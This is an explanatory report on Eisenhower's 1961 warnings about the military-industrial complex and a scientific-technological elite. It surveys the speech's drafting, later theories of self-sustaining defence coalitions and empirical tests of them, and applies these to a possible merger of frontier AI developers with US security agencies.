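# Eisenhower's warnings about the military-industrial complex and the scientific-technological elite, applied to frontier AI

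## What Eisenhower warned against in 1961

In his televised farewell address of 17 January 1961, three days before John F. Kennedy succeeded him, President Dwight D. Eisenhower warned that a large permanent military establishment and a large arms industry might together gain unwarranted influence over the US government. He called this combination the "military-industrial complex". Later in the address he warned that public policy might fall captive to a "scientific-technological elite", meaning experts whose technical knowledge could give them power nobody elected them to hold. "Military-industrial complex" became the best-known phrase of his presidency, and President Joe Biden adapted it in his own farewell address in 2025, when he spoke of a "tech-industrial complex".

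Both warnings bear on how the United States might organise work on artificial intelligence. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and analyse across many subjects; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are examples. In a fused national AI effort, such companies and a state's security agencies (its armed forces and intelligence services) would build or run advanced AI jointly, whoever formally owned the operation. A government laboratory full of company engineers would count, and so would a private company that ran its most advanced systems together with the Pentagon. The question is whether such an effort would produce a self-sustaining form of the coalition Eisenhower feared, one that voters, Congress and the courts could not reverse.

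### Two warnings, three dangers

Eisenhower warned of two threats in the speech transcribed in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address*, beginning with the arms industry. Until the Second World War, he said, the United States had no armaments industry, and civilian manufacturers made weapons when the country needed them. The Cold War left no time for that, so the country had built a permanent arms industry. Three and a half million people worked directly in the defence establishment, and annual military spending exceeded the net income of all US corporations. Eisenhower called the need for all this "imperative", but he worried about the political power that came with it and asked the country to guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought".

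Eisenhower warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought." A contractor that employs thousands of people in one congressional district has influence over that district's representative even if it never lobbies him. So the warning doesn't depend on a conspiracy, and it could hold even if the generals and executives all acted in good faith.

He then turned to research. It had become costly and formal, and scientists increasingly did it for the federal government or at its direction. In the universities, he said, "a government contract becomes virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity". He saw a constant risk that "Federal employment, project allocations, and the power of money" would dominate the nation's scholars. People who quote the address usually leave out this sentence, which comes just before his warning of the "equal and opposite danger" that policy could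 become the captive of a scientific-technological elite.

Eisenhower counted two threats, but his remarks on research contain two opposite dangers, which makes three in all. Soldiers and arms makers may influence the government. The government may control science because it pays for it. Experts may control the government because officials who cannot judge technical advice end up following it. Reporters combined these dangers from the first evening. In *Eisenhower cautions against 'Military-Industrial Complex' in farewell address*, a dispatch for the news agency UPI, Eaton wrote that the president had warned against a "military-scientific industrial elite", a phrase Eisenhower never used. Distinguishing the dangers is useful because reducing one can increase another. If Washington paid for a large body of AI research outside the companies, its officials would depend less on the companies'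 experts but would have more say over what researchers study.

### Sputnik, the missile gap and the budget

Eisenhower had long worried about a partnership between the military and industry. Harold Stassen, who served in his administration, recalled that at a December 1954 meeting the president told the military chiefs that if they and the leaders of industry ever teamed up, "they can dictate the whole country". *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), a history of his presidency from Cornell University Press, presents this remark alongside his defence policy, the New Look, which relied on nuclear deterrence to provide security at a cost the economy could sustain for decades.

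That policy came under heavy attack after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. According to American Heritage's *Eisenhower's Farewell* (2026), a committee Eisenhower had appointed concluded that his economies put the country at grave risk, and Democrats in Congress charged him with allowing a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Photographs from U-2 spy planes showed that the Soviets had deployed very few long-range missiles, but Eisenhower would not release the photographs. Studies in 1963 indicated that Soviet strength in such missiles in 1961 had been 3.5 percent of the official American estimate. When Eisenhower called for "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry", the public had been arguing over military spending for years without the fact that would have settled the argument, because he had withheld it.

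Eisenhower faced this pressure over Nike Zeus, an antimissile missile. In 1959 Congress moved to appropriate $137 million for it, and Eisenhower refused to begin production before the tests were complete. Western Electric, the lead contractor, and eight subcontractors then bought full-page newspaper advertisements showing where the contract money would go, and members of Congress from those areas made speeches about Soviet superiority. Eisenhower did not give way. Ralph Williams, a naval officer who helped write the farewell address, later said the air force had a similar network of suppliers and of congressmen whose districts gained from the contracts.

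The journalist James Ledbetter collected historians' explanations for why Eisenhower waited until he was leaving office to give his warning: he was a hypocrite, advisers and Congress had constrained him, his views had changed, or he trusted himself with the complex but not Kennedy. *Eisenhower for Our Time* finds none of these sufficient alone. It puts most weight on his growing unease at the cost of the arsenal after Sputnik, when accusations of a missile gap forced him to approve larger budgets than he thought necessary.

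John Correll, a former editor of the Air Force Association's magazine, is more sceptical of this story. Writing in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he traces the missile gap scare to a background statement by Eisenhower's secretary of defence in January 1959, and says Eisenhower added to it by telling reporters that American scientists were catching up. Correll writes for an interested party, since the association's campaign for the B-70 bomber had angered Eisenhower's administration. His point that the scare began within the administration is still fair, although industry and the air force may have prolonged it.

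### What the drafts show

The idea entered the speechwriters' files on 31 October 1960, in a memorandum by Williams. He and the chief speechwriter, Malcolm Moos, had been reading a congressional report which found that the hundred largest defence contractors employed some 1,400 retired officers above the rank of major, including 261 generals and admirals. Williams wrote of a "war-based industrial complex" and the risk that "merchants of death" might dictate national policy. *Eisenhower's farewell addresses*, a memoir by the third speechwriter, Hess, quotes Williams's explanation that he chose "complex" because he had come to the end of a sentence and needed a word to finish it.

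For decades, historians relied on Williams's account that "military" replaced "war-based" only in later drafts. Then Moos's son found 21 previously unknown drafts among his father's papers in a Minnesota boathouse, and the first already used "military", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Papers shed new light on Eisenhower's farewell address* (2010). The two accounts are broadly consistent if Williams made the change between his memorandum and that draft.

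Schlesinger, in *Fifty Years of the Military-Industrial Complex ... Drafting Ike's Farewell*, reports that one version of the speech had "military-industrial-congressional complex" and that "congressional" was dropped because Eisenhower thought it rude to harangue Congress in its own chamber, where he then planned to speak. *Eisenhower for Our Time* finds no record of this in the surviving drafts. Either way, Eisenhower did regard legislators as part of the complex. In his memoirs he described how every community with a plant or a base presses its representatives to keep that facility at full strength.

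The edits recorded in the drafts mostly soften the charge. Milton Eisenhower, the president's brother, added the reference to an alert citizenry by hand on 30 December. Moos added "whether sought or unsought" so that nobody would think the president was accusing soldiers and manufacturers of plotting against American liberties. Between October and January, the writers moved from merchants of death, who mean harm, to an influence that can arise whether or not anyone intends it.

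### Whom he meant by the elite

Eisenhower named no members of the scientific-technological elite in the address. He is very unlikely to have meant scientific advisers in general, because he had done more than most presidents to involve them. In November 1957 he moved an existing science committee into the White House, under James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, which records a meeting on missiles, shows the division of labour he wanted. Killian said that his group gave advice "from the technical standpoint solely", and Eisenhower replied that the secretary of defence would make the decision.

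Some scientists went beyond technical advice. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller insisted through much of the 1950s that a ban on nuclear tests would endanger the country, so Eisenhower held back from seeking one, though he was inclined to. He changed course only after a rival group of experts, Killian's committee, gave him a different technical opinion. This is about the clearest example of the third danger in his presidency.

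Herbert York, a physicist on the same committee, described another kind of scientist in an interview that the National Security Archive holds. In December 1957 York led a review of the two American satellite programmes. He told Eisenhower that the German engineer Wernher von Braun's army rocket had an even chance of working the first time, and that the navy's had an even chance of ever working. York backed the army rocket, but he called von Braun and his superiors "good publicists" and thought that others had greatly exaggerated von Braun's importance to American missiles.

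The day after the address, a reporter asked Eisenhower about the scientific-technological elite. He answered by talking about magazine advertisements full of Titan and Atlas missiles, which he called "an insidious penetration of our own minds". His answer was mostly about selling weapons and had little to do with scientists. Together with the test-ban quarrel, it suggests that he had in mind technical men who campaigned for particular weapons, a description that fits both Teller and von Braun.

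According to American Heritage, Killian also persuaded Eisenhower to drop "scientific" from the draft phrase "military-industrial-scientific complex". Schlesinger dates that draft to early December 1960, but the Eisenhower Presidential Library records that the chemist George Kistiakowsky had replaced Killian as science adviser in July 1959. Either Killian stepped in after leaving the post or American Heritage credits the wrong man. In both versions, a scientist close to the president got the word removed, though the speech still included a warning about scientists.

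### How Congress controls defence

Eisenhower looked to citizens for a remedy, and citizens act on defence mostly through Congress. Congress's strongest power is its control of spending. The Constitution forbids the Treasury to spend without an appropriation passed by Congress, and it limits appropriations for the army to two years, so the military must keep asking Congress for money. Congress can also pass laws that create an agency, set the rules for buying weapons or forbid a programme outright, and the Senate must consent to treaties. Congressional committees hold hearings, at which officials and executives testify, and publish their findings. The count of retired officers that alarmed Moos and Williams came from a report of this kind.

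None of these instruments serves only to restrain the military-industrial complex. Congress wanted to give Nike Zeus more money than the president did, and Senator Stuart Symington used a subcommittee report to demand a larger air force. In 1934 and 1935 Senator Gerald Nye held 93 hearings on the arms makers of the First World War, until Congress cut off his funds for accusing the late President Woodrow Wilson of concealing information. Scholars later used the term "iron triangle" for the alliance of an agency, the firms it pays and the legislators who fund it. If such an alliance exists, Congress is part of the complex it ought to supervise.

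### Four claims that evidence can check

Eisenhower warned about the military-industrial complex but did not explain how it works. This report divides the strong form of the thesis that people now apply to AI into four claims. Neither Eisenhower nor his historians made this division.

1. The parties depend on each other.
2. They share an interest in expansion.
3. The arrangement outlasts its justification.
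4. Voters, Congress and the courts can no longer reverse it.

The claim requires that the government and the firms depended on each other, but the record of 1961 offers stronger evidence for the government's dependence than for the firms'. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that by 1958 government arsenals made less than 10 percent of American weapons, so the government plainly needed the firms. Thirty of the fifty largest industrial corporations did defence work, but for some it was only part of their business, and a company with large civilian sales can walk away from a military contract.

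The claim that the parties share an interest in expansion is the closest to Eisenhower's own words. He wrote in his memoirs that the services are rarely satisfied with their budgets and that larger spending means larger profits. Rivalry between the services does not necessarily weaken the claim. York recalled that the army used von Braun to compete with the air force, and in those years the services ran the Redstone, Atlas, Titan, Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes side by side. Evidence against the claim would have to show one party limiting another's growth.

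Whether the arrangement outlasts its justification depends on the measure. Correll notes that defence took 9.3 percent of gross domestic product in 1961 and about 3.1 percent when he wrote, nearly sixty years later, and he finds it hard to see a threat to society in that. But the share can fall while the military establishment grows, if the economy grows faster. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, more than half of the rise in military spending since 1961 came in the first decade of this century, after the attacks of September 2001. A better test is what happens to programmes and budgets when the threat that justified them shrinks or proves imaginary, as the missile gap did.

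Eisenhower never made the last claim. He spoke of a "potential" for misplaced power, and he said that citizens could compel the machinery to serve peaceful ends. The record gives that confidence some support. He held off Nike Zeus, the B-70 ended as two prototypes, and in 1963 the Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19 over the Air Force Association's opposition. But these decisions each concerned one weapon or one treaty, and the permanent arms industry survived them all. To establish the claim for a fused AI effort, one would have to show that a Congress, an electorate or a court that wanted to end the whole arrangement could not do so, because it lacked the knowledge, the legal power or a tolerable substitute.

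## How scholars explained a coalition that sustains itself, 1941 to 1981

Between 1941 and 1981, six American scholars proposed explanations of how soldiers, officials, firms and experts might come to hold power together or over one another. The first wrote twenty years before Eisenhower's farewell address. The six disagreed about who controls whom, which affects what a remedy could achieve. Limits on company lobbying, for example, would change little if officials already directed the companies.

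### Soldiers in charge, or a joint elite

In *The Garrison State*, the political scientist Harold Lasswell (1941) imagined a world in which "specialists on violence" had displaced businessmen as the most powerful group in society. He started from air war, which exposed civilians to the same danger as troops, so a government at war had to manage the whole country, including its factories and morale. Officers who wanted to run such a war would have to learn the skills of the civilian manager and the publicist, and Lasswell expected soldiering and management to merge.

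In a fully developed garrison state, rulers choose their own successors, plebiscites replace elections, and the legislature disappears or meets briefly each year to ratify decisions, though the language of democracy survives. Lasswell distinguished "authority", the power people formally expect an institution to have, from "control", the power it actually has. A Congress that still voted on an AI programme but lacked the knowledge to refuse it would have authority without control.

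In Lasswell's picture, the rulers limit civilian production in favour of weapons and depend on "war scares" to keep the public willing to consume less. He thought that scares which never ended in fighting would lose their effect, and that the rulers would then want some bloodshed. He offered this as a picture of something probable, to help scholars decide what to study, and denied that it was a forecast. The United States kept competitive elections and a working legislature through the Cold War, so the full picture never came about there, but his point about war scares could still hold without the rest.

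Fifteen years later the sociologist C. Wright Mills (1956), in *The Power Elite*, argued that three groups ruled jointly: the heads of the large corporations, the senior military officers and a small "political directorate" at the top of the executive branch. Business, the military and the federal government had each become so large and centralised that a few leaders could make decisions of national consequence. People also moved between these groups. Corporate executives entered government during the New Deal and came to dominate it in the Second World War. The New Republic's *Whatever Happened to the Power Elite?* recounts that generals retired to defence companies and argued for larger military budgets. Members of Congress sank to the middle levels of power.

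Pluralist theory dominated political science when Mills was writing, according to Jacobin's *Reading C. Wright Mills in the Age of Trump* (2026). Pluralists held that many organised groups compete for influence and that none wins on every issue. Mills accepted that groups competed this way in Congress, but he thought that this settled only secondary questions and that the elite decided matters of war and peace.

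Shared careers do not prove shared aims, which is a difficulty for his account. Two men who have both sat on an aircraft company's board may still want different bombers. To show that the elite rules, one would need cases in which its members agreed on a decision, other powerful groups opposed them, and the elite won. Nevertheless, in *Beyond the Iron Triangle*, a doctoral thesis on the military-industrial complex, Salisbury (2024) judges Mills's book the best theoretical basis yet, though an incomplete one. Her own account adds universities as a separate party.

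### Why scientists might lack the unity to rule

The political scientist Don K. Price answered Eisenhower's fear of a scientific-technological elite in *The Scientific Estate* (1965). Price had helped draft the laws that created the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Science Foundation, according to Todayinsci's *Don K. Price*.

Price divided public life into four estates, ordered from those who seek truth to those who exercise power: scientists, professions (such as engineering and medicine), administrators and politicians. He argued that an estate can claim more freedom to govern itself the closer it is to truth, and must answer more to the public as it nears power. A scientist who wants to decide policy must therefore give up that freedom and argue as one politician among others. Scientists also lack the unity of a ruling class, since they disagree about policy and their training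 does not settle questions of value. Price thought science could criticise political power because it "claims no power itself".

The test-ban quarrel fits Price's view, since an elected politician chose between rival experts. But Price was describing scientists spread over many universities and laboratories. A frontier AI developer puts its researchers under one management, sells their work to the government and lobbies on policy. If several developers gave competing advice, officials could still choose between them. A merger that put most of the best-informed people into one organisation would remove much of that protection.

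### The Pentagon as head office

Seymour Melman, a professor of industrial engineering, argued in *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970) that the Pentagon had become the head office of the arms industry and that the contractors were its divisions. He thought people who worried about companies controlling the government had the relationship backwards. Eisenhower's complex had been a loose collaboration that worked mainly through buying and selling. Then Robert McNamara left the presidency of the Ford Motor Company to become Kennedy's secretary of defence. According to Melman's later chapter, *The American Corporate-State Regime*, McNamara set up at the Pentagon the kind of central office that large corporations used to direct their divisions.

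Melman defined a management as the body that raises capital and decides what to produce, how to produce it, in what quantity and for whom. He found in the Pentagon's procurement manuals that its officials did these things. A contractor needed permission to subcontract. Government officers, some with offices inside the plants, could review a firm's designs and order changes. The Pentagon owned only a minority of the industry's capital, but Melman pointed out that the managers of an ordinary corporation need not own its factories either. The government had further control as the only customer for many firms' weapons, a condition economists call monopsony, and as the owner of plant and equipment that contractors used. In 1967 they were using more than $5 billion worth of it, according to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books.

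Melman disagreed with critics, who often cite the movement of executives into the Pentagon as proof that industry controls it. He replied that a corporation's head office regularly recruits people from its divisions, and nobody concludes that the divisions run the head office.

Melman also explained why so powerful a buyer paid so much. A private company must sell its products for more than they cost. The Pentagon's managers received new money from Congress each year and wanted to maintain and enlarge the industry they directed, so high costs did not threaten them. The price of the F-111, a warplane built by General Dynamics, rose from a first estimate of $3.9 million per aircraft to $12.7 million by December 1969. Melman thought that by paying for such overruns, the Pentagon was in effect granting capital to one of its own divisions. In *How the Military Economy Works*, Melman (1974) called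 the system state capitalism, "a business economy whose top directorate is located in government".

Much of this evidence consists of rules. Officials' right to order changes does not show that they used it against a contractor's wishes, or that they knew enough to do so. Cancelled projects are some evidence of real power. The New York Review of Books counted 68 that the Pentagon ended between 1953 and 1968, after spending $10.5 billion on them. Melman described Congress as a willing source of money, but ProMarket reports that Congress pressed postwar military managers to hold their budgets down, which led them to look for business methods. Melman's reviewer admired the book but admitted being unable to tell whether the military establishment was independent of the economy that supported it.

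### The production line that must not close

In work published in 1973, James Kurth, a political scientist at Swarthmore College, explained weapons contracts as the result of two pressures on the government, without assuming that anyone directed the process. Under the follow-on imperative, a producer whose large contract is ending tends to receive a new one, usually for a similar weapon. Under the bail-out imperative, the government rescues a large producer that is in financial trouble. Kurth presented his evidence to Congress in hearings printed as the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977).

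Kurth identified nine major aerospace production lines and charted what each had built since 1960. A line that finished one large contract usually began another within a year. A new aircraft took about three years to develop, so the Pentagon normally awarded the next contract about that long before the old production ended. The new product resembled the old one. Lockheed's plant in Georgia went from the C-130 transport to the C-141 and then to the C-5A, and its missile division in California went from Polaris to Poseidon to Trident. Kurth thought the pattern could explain 15 of 17 major contracts.

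Each step in the process looks sensible. Senior officers regard a large production line as a national resource, since only a few companies can build a bomber or a fighter. The company's managers, bankers and workers agree, and building a weapon similar to the last one disrupts the factory least. Industry makes the same case openly. In its 2009 paper *Unseen Cost*, the Aerospace Industries Association warned that a company can eliminate a military capability within weeks, but the country then needs years to re-create it. The process skips the question of whether the country needs another weapon of that type at all. Kurth believed that bombers, for example, were already becoming obsolete.

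Kurth cited three cases against the objection that experienced firms win because they build better weapons. In each case, higher officials overruled the choice of the official board that had compared the bids. They gave the F-111 contract to General Dynamics instead of Boeing, the C-5A to Lockheed instead of Boeing, and the Apollo spacecraft to North American instead of Martin.

Jacques Gansler, a former Pentagon official who testified at the same hearing, accepted the pattern but explained it differently. He argued that a company running out of work makes an attractive proposal, because it puts its best people on the next bid and offers a low price. The three boards' recommendations are evidence against this explanation, because the boards had seen the proposals and preferred others. But the government kept other boards' recommendations secret, so outsiders could not tell how typical these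 three were. Gansler also cited a recent helicopter contract, which the Pentagon had given to a firm that already had more than 1,000 helicopters to build, although a rival, Vertol, badly needed the work.

Both rescues Kurth described began with trouble over an airliner. General Dynamics lost so much on the Convair 880 that, in his judgement, it needed the F-111 contract to escape bankruptcy. Lockheed's L-1011 brought that company so close to collapse in the early 1970s that only government guarantees of its bank loans saved it. Melman also cited the F-111, as proof that the Pentagon kept its divisions alive for its own purposes. The award doesn't settle which of them was right, because the record would look the same whether a strong buyer was preserving a supplier or a strong supplier was extracting a contract. A Senate subcommittee investigated the award for seven years and filled thirteen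 volumes with hearings, according to The New York Review of Books, but the F-111 had gone into production long before the final report came out.

Kurth did not claim that these pressures explain every contract, and he thought a fair-minded analyst could justify the Trident missile on military grounds. The pressures also do not always prevail. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter cancelled production of the B-1 bomber, and 9,000 people lost their jobs overnight.

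### The iron triangle, one exchange at a time

Kurth gave Congress a minor part in his explanation. He noted that six of the nine production lines were in California, Texas and New York, states with many electoral votes. Gordon Adams, an analyst at the Council on Economic Priorities, a New York research group, treated legislators as full participants in *The Iron Triangle* (1981). He described how contractors such as Boeing, Grumman and Northrop ran Washington offices, contributed to campaigns, hired government officials and sat on federal advisory committees. The theory is easiest to follow as a set of exchanges between the agency, the firm and the legislator.

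The agency pays the firm to develop a weapon, then orders the finished product, and often provides plant and equipment too. In return, the agency gets weapons it cannot build itself and advice on what to ask for next, and some of its officers get the prospect of a second career. If the agency stopped buying from the firm, it might wait years for another supplier, and Congress could meanwhile give the money to a rival service. If the firm stopped selling to the agency, it would lose a customer who pays for its research and be left with specialised factories that have few other uses. Moving into civilian markets could also go badly, as it did with the airliners Kurth described.

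The firm gives the legislator jobs and subcontracts in the district, campaign money, and arguments for the programme. In return, it gets votes for funding and help when the Pentagon hesitates. Gansler told the Joint Committee on Defense Production that Congress itself had kept some production lines open for years with money the Pentagon had not requested. A legislator who voted to close the local plant would lose support at home, while nearly all the savings would go to taxpayers in other districts. A firm that stopped courting legislators would leave its competitors to win their support.

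The legislator gives the agency its budget and legal authority, and can make a committee's questions easy or hard. The agency can send bases and contracts to the legislator's district, and it supplies the expert information the committee needs. A legislator who attacks the agency risks losing both, and an agency that ignores an important committee member puts its next budget at risk.

In this theory, the coalition can last without anyone commanding it or liking it. Any party that leaves while the others stay does worse, which game theory calls an equilibrium. Breaking it would require changing what the parties gain or lose. Adams recommended that contractors disclose more of their political activity and that Congress and the public examine the relationship more closely. Disclosure might embarrass a legislator, but the legislator would still benefit from the jobs in the district.

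Salisbury objects that the triangle is too rigid, because the parties and their relations change over time. She also argues that waste and gaps in capability are evidence against a deliberate plan, and that the effects come from many actors who do not coordinate. This argument is compatible with the exchanges described above. Her objection about rigidity matters for AI because new companies could replace old contractors without ending the bargains with agencies and legislators.

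### Concentrated benefits and diffuse costs

Taxpayers pay for the triangle but are not part of it. A hypothetical example shows why their position is weak. Suppose a weapons programme costs $13 billion a year. Spread over 130 million households, that is $100 each. If the programme supports 26,000 jobs, it brings in $500,000 of revenue per job, though a worker takes home far less because that sum also covers materials and profits.

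Both sides have the same total at stake, but each worker on the programme has more at stake than each household. A household that spent a weekend studying the programme and writing to its representative could save at most $100, and it would save the same amount if other households did the work. Every household therefore has a reason to leave the work to others. A worker on the programme has a reason to vote on this issue alone, and the company already has a Washington office and a list of its employees. The programme can therefore survive even if it is worth much less than $13 billion to the country.

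The American Prospect (2001) applied this reasoning to the decade after the Cold War. It argued that the Americans who would have gained most from spending defence savings on public services took no part in the security debate, while contractors, the Pentagon and Congress resisted even modest efforts to convert military industry to civilian work. The reasoning explains why programmes with concentrated benefits are hard to end, but Carter stopped the B-1 despite its large workforce, and the reasoning does little to explain which programmes end anyway.

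### Threat inflation and the missile gap

Few households would object to paying $100 for a weapon they thought kept them alive. Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports, and the missile gap is the standard American case. After Sputnik, the United States could not count Soviet missiles reliably, so analysts estimated how many the Soviet Union might be able to build. People can easily start treating such an estimate as a prediction of how many missiles the Soviet Union will have.

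Almost everyone with access to the figures had a reason to prefer the higher ones. An official who underestimates an enemy may share the blame for a catastrophe, but overestimating it wastes money and may never be discovered. The air force wanted missiles, the companies wanted to build them, and the Democrats could use the higher figures against a Republican president. Sceptics could not answer them without the secret U-2 photographs. Although the missile gap was imaginary, Kurth's chart shows a build-up of both Minuteman and Polaris missiles in 1961.

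Melman's reviewer in The New York Review of Books listed bomber gaps and antiballistic missile gaps beside the missile gap, and described a closed loop in which each discovery of a weakness justified more arms and more public support. Lasswell had foreseen something similar when he wrote about war scares. But the rulers he described depend on scares to stay in power, whereas the missile gap scare did not have to be planned for that purpose. Part of it came from Eisenhower's own secretary of defence, who had an interest in calming the alarm.

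According to the reviewer, the Pentagon and most political scientists held the conventional view that American forces had grown under civilian direction, in measured response to events abroad. That view is partly right, because the Soviet Union did have nuclear weapons and had put a satellite into orbit before the United States, so some response was reasonable. But the size of the response rested on an error that benefited several parties, and the people who paid for the buildup could not detect the error.

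### What each theory predicts for AI

The six scholars' theories have different implications for a merger between AI companies and the state, though none of them wrote about one.

Adams and Kurth come closest to predicting that firms would hold power over the government. Officials would grow dependent on a developer's models, computing centres and staff, and the developer would receive its next contract before the last one ended, even if it no longer had the best system. The clearest sign would be officials renewing a contract after their own evaluators had preferred a competitor. The developer would have power because officials could not risk letting it fail, though neither man thought that firms give the government orders. Support in Congress might be weaker than it was for aircraft, since a finished data centre employs far fewer people than an aircraft factory.

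Melman would expect government officials to control the AI companies. They would decide which models the companies trained and who could use them, and they could punish a company that refused. Private ownership would make little difference, because the owners would not be managing the work. In Lasswell's darker version, military and intelligence officers would learn to run the technology themselves, and Congress and the courts would keep their formal authority after losing effective control.

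On Mills's theory, the merger would produce a single elite. Company founders, generals and presidential appointees would exchange posts and settle their disagreements in private, and Congress would learn of important decisions afterwards. Replacing the companies' executives or the officials who supervised them would change little, because the replacements would come from the same circle.

Price and the pluralists would expect continued rivalry. Developers would compete for contracts, agencies would want different things from them, and scientists would contradict each other in public, so an elected official could set one adviser against another. This requires at least two independent sources of expertise to survive the merger. For rivalry to limit the coalition, one of the competitors must also stand to gain from a smaller programme, or from none. Boeing and General Dynamics competed hard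 for the F-111, but the country would have bought a new warplane whichever of them won, so their competition decided who got the money.

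## What the tests of those explanations found, 1973 to 2021

Scholars argued about the military-industrial complex for years before many of them tested the theory. In *Testing the Theory of the Military-Industrial Complex*, Rosen (1973) reported that a search of the American Political Science Review for 1956 to 1970 had not found the phrase once. The book, which he edited, collected studies that compared the theory with evidence from the United States and the Soviet Union. Over the next five decades, other researchers examined congressional votes, the fates of individual companies, defence budgets and the careers of former officials. They found fairly good evidence that the complex influences which weapons the government buys, but much weaker evidence that it determines total spending or leads the country into wars.

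### The first tests

Rosen set out a demanding version of the theory. It holds that soldiers, arms makers, senior officials and legislators from defence districts work together to keep military spending high, that they justify this spending by exaggerating foreign threats, and that they have more influence over defence than any coalition that opposes them.

The studies partly supported these explanations. Both countries had large industries that were allied with the armed forces and whose managers gained from military spending. In the United States, new weapons tended to pass from development into production with little resistance, especially when a major production line stood idle. But civilians still controlled the generals, and defence work was no more profitable than other work. Members of Congress from districts that depended on defence were not significantly more hawkish than their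 colleagues.

Rosen still thought Mills was essentially right, though some of his contributors doubted the theory was useful. He argued that the complex works mainly through beliefs, in that people whose interests depend on defence come to overestimate foreign threats. If nearly every member of Congress shares such a belief, members from defence districts will vote much like the others. That is possible, but the votes would look the same if the complex had no influence and members were responding to a real threat. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to know how dangerous the Soviet Union really was.

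The finding about idle production lines matches Kurth's follow-on imperative. Kurth had fitted his theory to contracts the Pentagon had already awarded, so later awards test it better. In 1981, for example, President Ronald Reagan ordered 100 of a revised version of the B-1, the bomber Carter had cancelled, from the same manufacturer. This looks like the pattern Kurth described, but Reagan was expanding almost everything. Mullins (2025), in *The Myths of the Last Supper*, puts the growth of the defence budget between 1980 and 1985 at 40 percent. With that much to spend, Reagan might have bought the bomber even if its factory had been busy. Falling budgets, as in the 1990s, are a harder test of the theory.

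Rosen concluded from the idle production lines that officials should decide on new weapons while factories are still busy, because companies press less hard then. A government could likewise decide on an AI developer's next contract while the developer has plenty of other customers.

### Whether defence jobs decide votes

The iron triangle implies that a legislator with a defence plant in the district will vote for more defence spending. The political scientist Kenneth Mayer tested this in *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991) and found that the location of contracts did little to explain how members of Congress voted. Thorpe acknowledges in *The American Warfare State* (2014) that most statistical research supports this finding. Yet many case studies describe legislators fighting hard for weapons built in their own districts or states.

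Both can be true, because a representative who campaigns to save a local aircraft might vote for the whole defence budget anyway, as might a colleague with no plant to protect. The campaign could then affect which aircraft the Pentagon buys without changing either member's vote on the budget.

Rebecca Thorpe thought earlier researchers had also measured the wrong thing. They usually counted the defence money or facilities in a district and assumed that the same amount mattered equally everywhere. But a city with half a million jobs would survive the loss of 5,000 defence jobs, though it would hurt, while the same loss could be a disaster for a rural district with 40,000 jobs. Thorpe therefore wanted to measure how much each district's economy relied on defence. She collected the locations of the major weapons companies, which earlier studies had mostly left out, and traced contracts to the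 subcontractors, who eventually receive most of the money.

Thorpe measured a district's reliance on defence by combining its number of defence facilities with how thinly populated it was. The average district had about two facilities, and one had 16. She found that members from reliant districts pressed for continued defence spending whatever their views on national security. She also found that defence work had spread into rural and semirural areas, where it accounts for a larger share of jobs and revenue.

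Thorpe's measure has a weakness, because thinly populated districts differ from cities in their politics as well as their economies. They tend to elect Republicans, who averaged 0.88 in her data on a scale from 0 to 1 for support of defence spending, compared with 0.41 for Democrats.

Carlos Seiglie and Jun Xiang (2021) studied votes on military spending in the House of Representatives from 2011 to 2013 and found that party mattered most. Of the 120 members who voted against the annual defence bill, 104 were Democrats. According to a summary by the War Prevention Initiative, a peace research group, support for military spending was also higher in districts with more veterans and lower in districts where more people had a college education. Contributions from defence interests had a smaller effect, and the presence of a base or an arms manufacturer had no apparent effect.

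This result does not directly contradict Thorpe's, since Seiglie and Xiang recorded whether a district had an arms maker, not how much it relied on one. Party may also reflect where the money goes. In *How the American military economy promotes bipartisan support for large defense budgets*, Thorpe (2016) points out that Democrats in Congress supported military spending more than Republicans did in the 1950s. By the 1980s the parties had switched positions, after defence contracts had flowed to the South and West and the South had begun to vote Republican. If contracts helped shape each party's position, comparing members of the same party will miss part of the contracts' effect. But the South changed parties for many other reasons, and Thorpe also gives weight to how voters perceive foreign threats.

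There is evidence that voters' opinions can move the defence budget on their own. In 1980 the public strongly favoured a larger budget, and Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, found that representatives responded to this when they voted on Reagan's build-up. Seiglie and Xiang found no such effect thirty years later.

Thorpe's work suggests how an AI programme might win lasting support in Congress even if it employed few people. A data centre that paid a large part of a rural county's taxes could matter as much to the county's representative as a factory would, while members from cities might have little reason to care about it.

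### Companies that disappeared and production lines that stayed

Curtiss-Wright is the best-known case of a large contractor that nobody saved. During the Second World War it held more defence contracts than any company except General Motors, and between 1940 and 1945 it built 29,269 aircraft and 142,840 aircraft engines. HistoryNet describes how it used lobbyists, legislators and influential friends to get what it wanted. Another HistoryNet article, *The Airplane Division of Curtiss-Wright Corporation*, reports that the division finished its last aircraft, a prototype, in early 1948, dismissed its engineers in 1950 and closed its last assembly plant in March 1951.

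The list of leading aerospace suppliers barely changed from year to year during the Cold War, so many analysts believed that a military-industrial complex protected its members. Gholz (2000) used the histories of Curtiss-Wright's three divisions to test that explanation against three others, and concluded that the company's collapse was evidence against it. The last closure, in March 1951, supports his conclusion because the company failed to keep its aircraft business even when the government badly needed aircraft. The United States had by then been fighting in Korea for nine months and was rearming.

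The company's caution was part of the cause. According to *The Jetmakers*, a history of the aerospace industry, its president expected a depression after the war, so he saved cash and moved slowly on new designs. Political connections did not make up for a lack of aircraft that the services wanted. The corporation survived, much smaller, but left the business that had made it powerful.

Still, this was one company, and its aircraft division collapsed while the permanent arms industry was only beginning to form. The case shows that the government does not rescue every large contractor. Kurth claimed only that it tends to, and he based that claim on the 1960s and 1970s.

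Many more companies disappeared after the Cold War. Hot Air's *Trump, Ike, and the myth of the military-industrial complex* (2020) quotes Christian Brose, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, who counted 107 major defence firms at the end of the Cold War and five by the end of the 1990s. The article argues that more of the firms would have survived if the complex had been so powerful.

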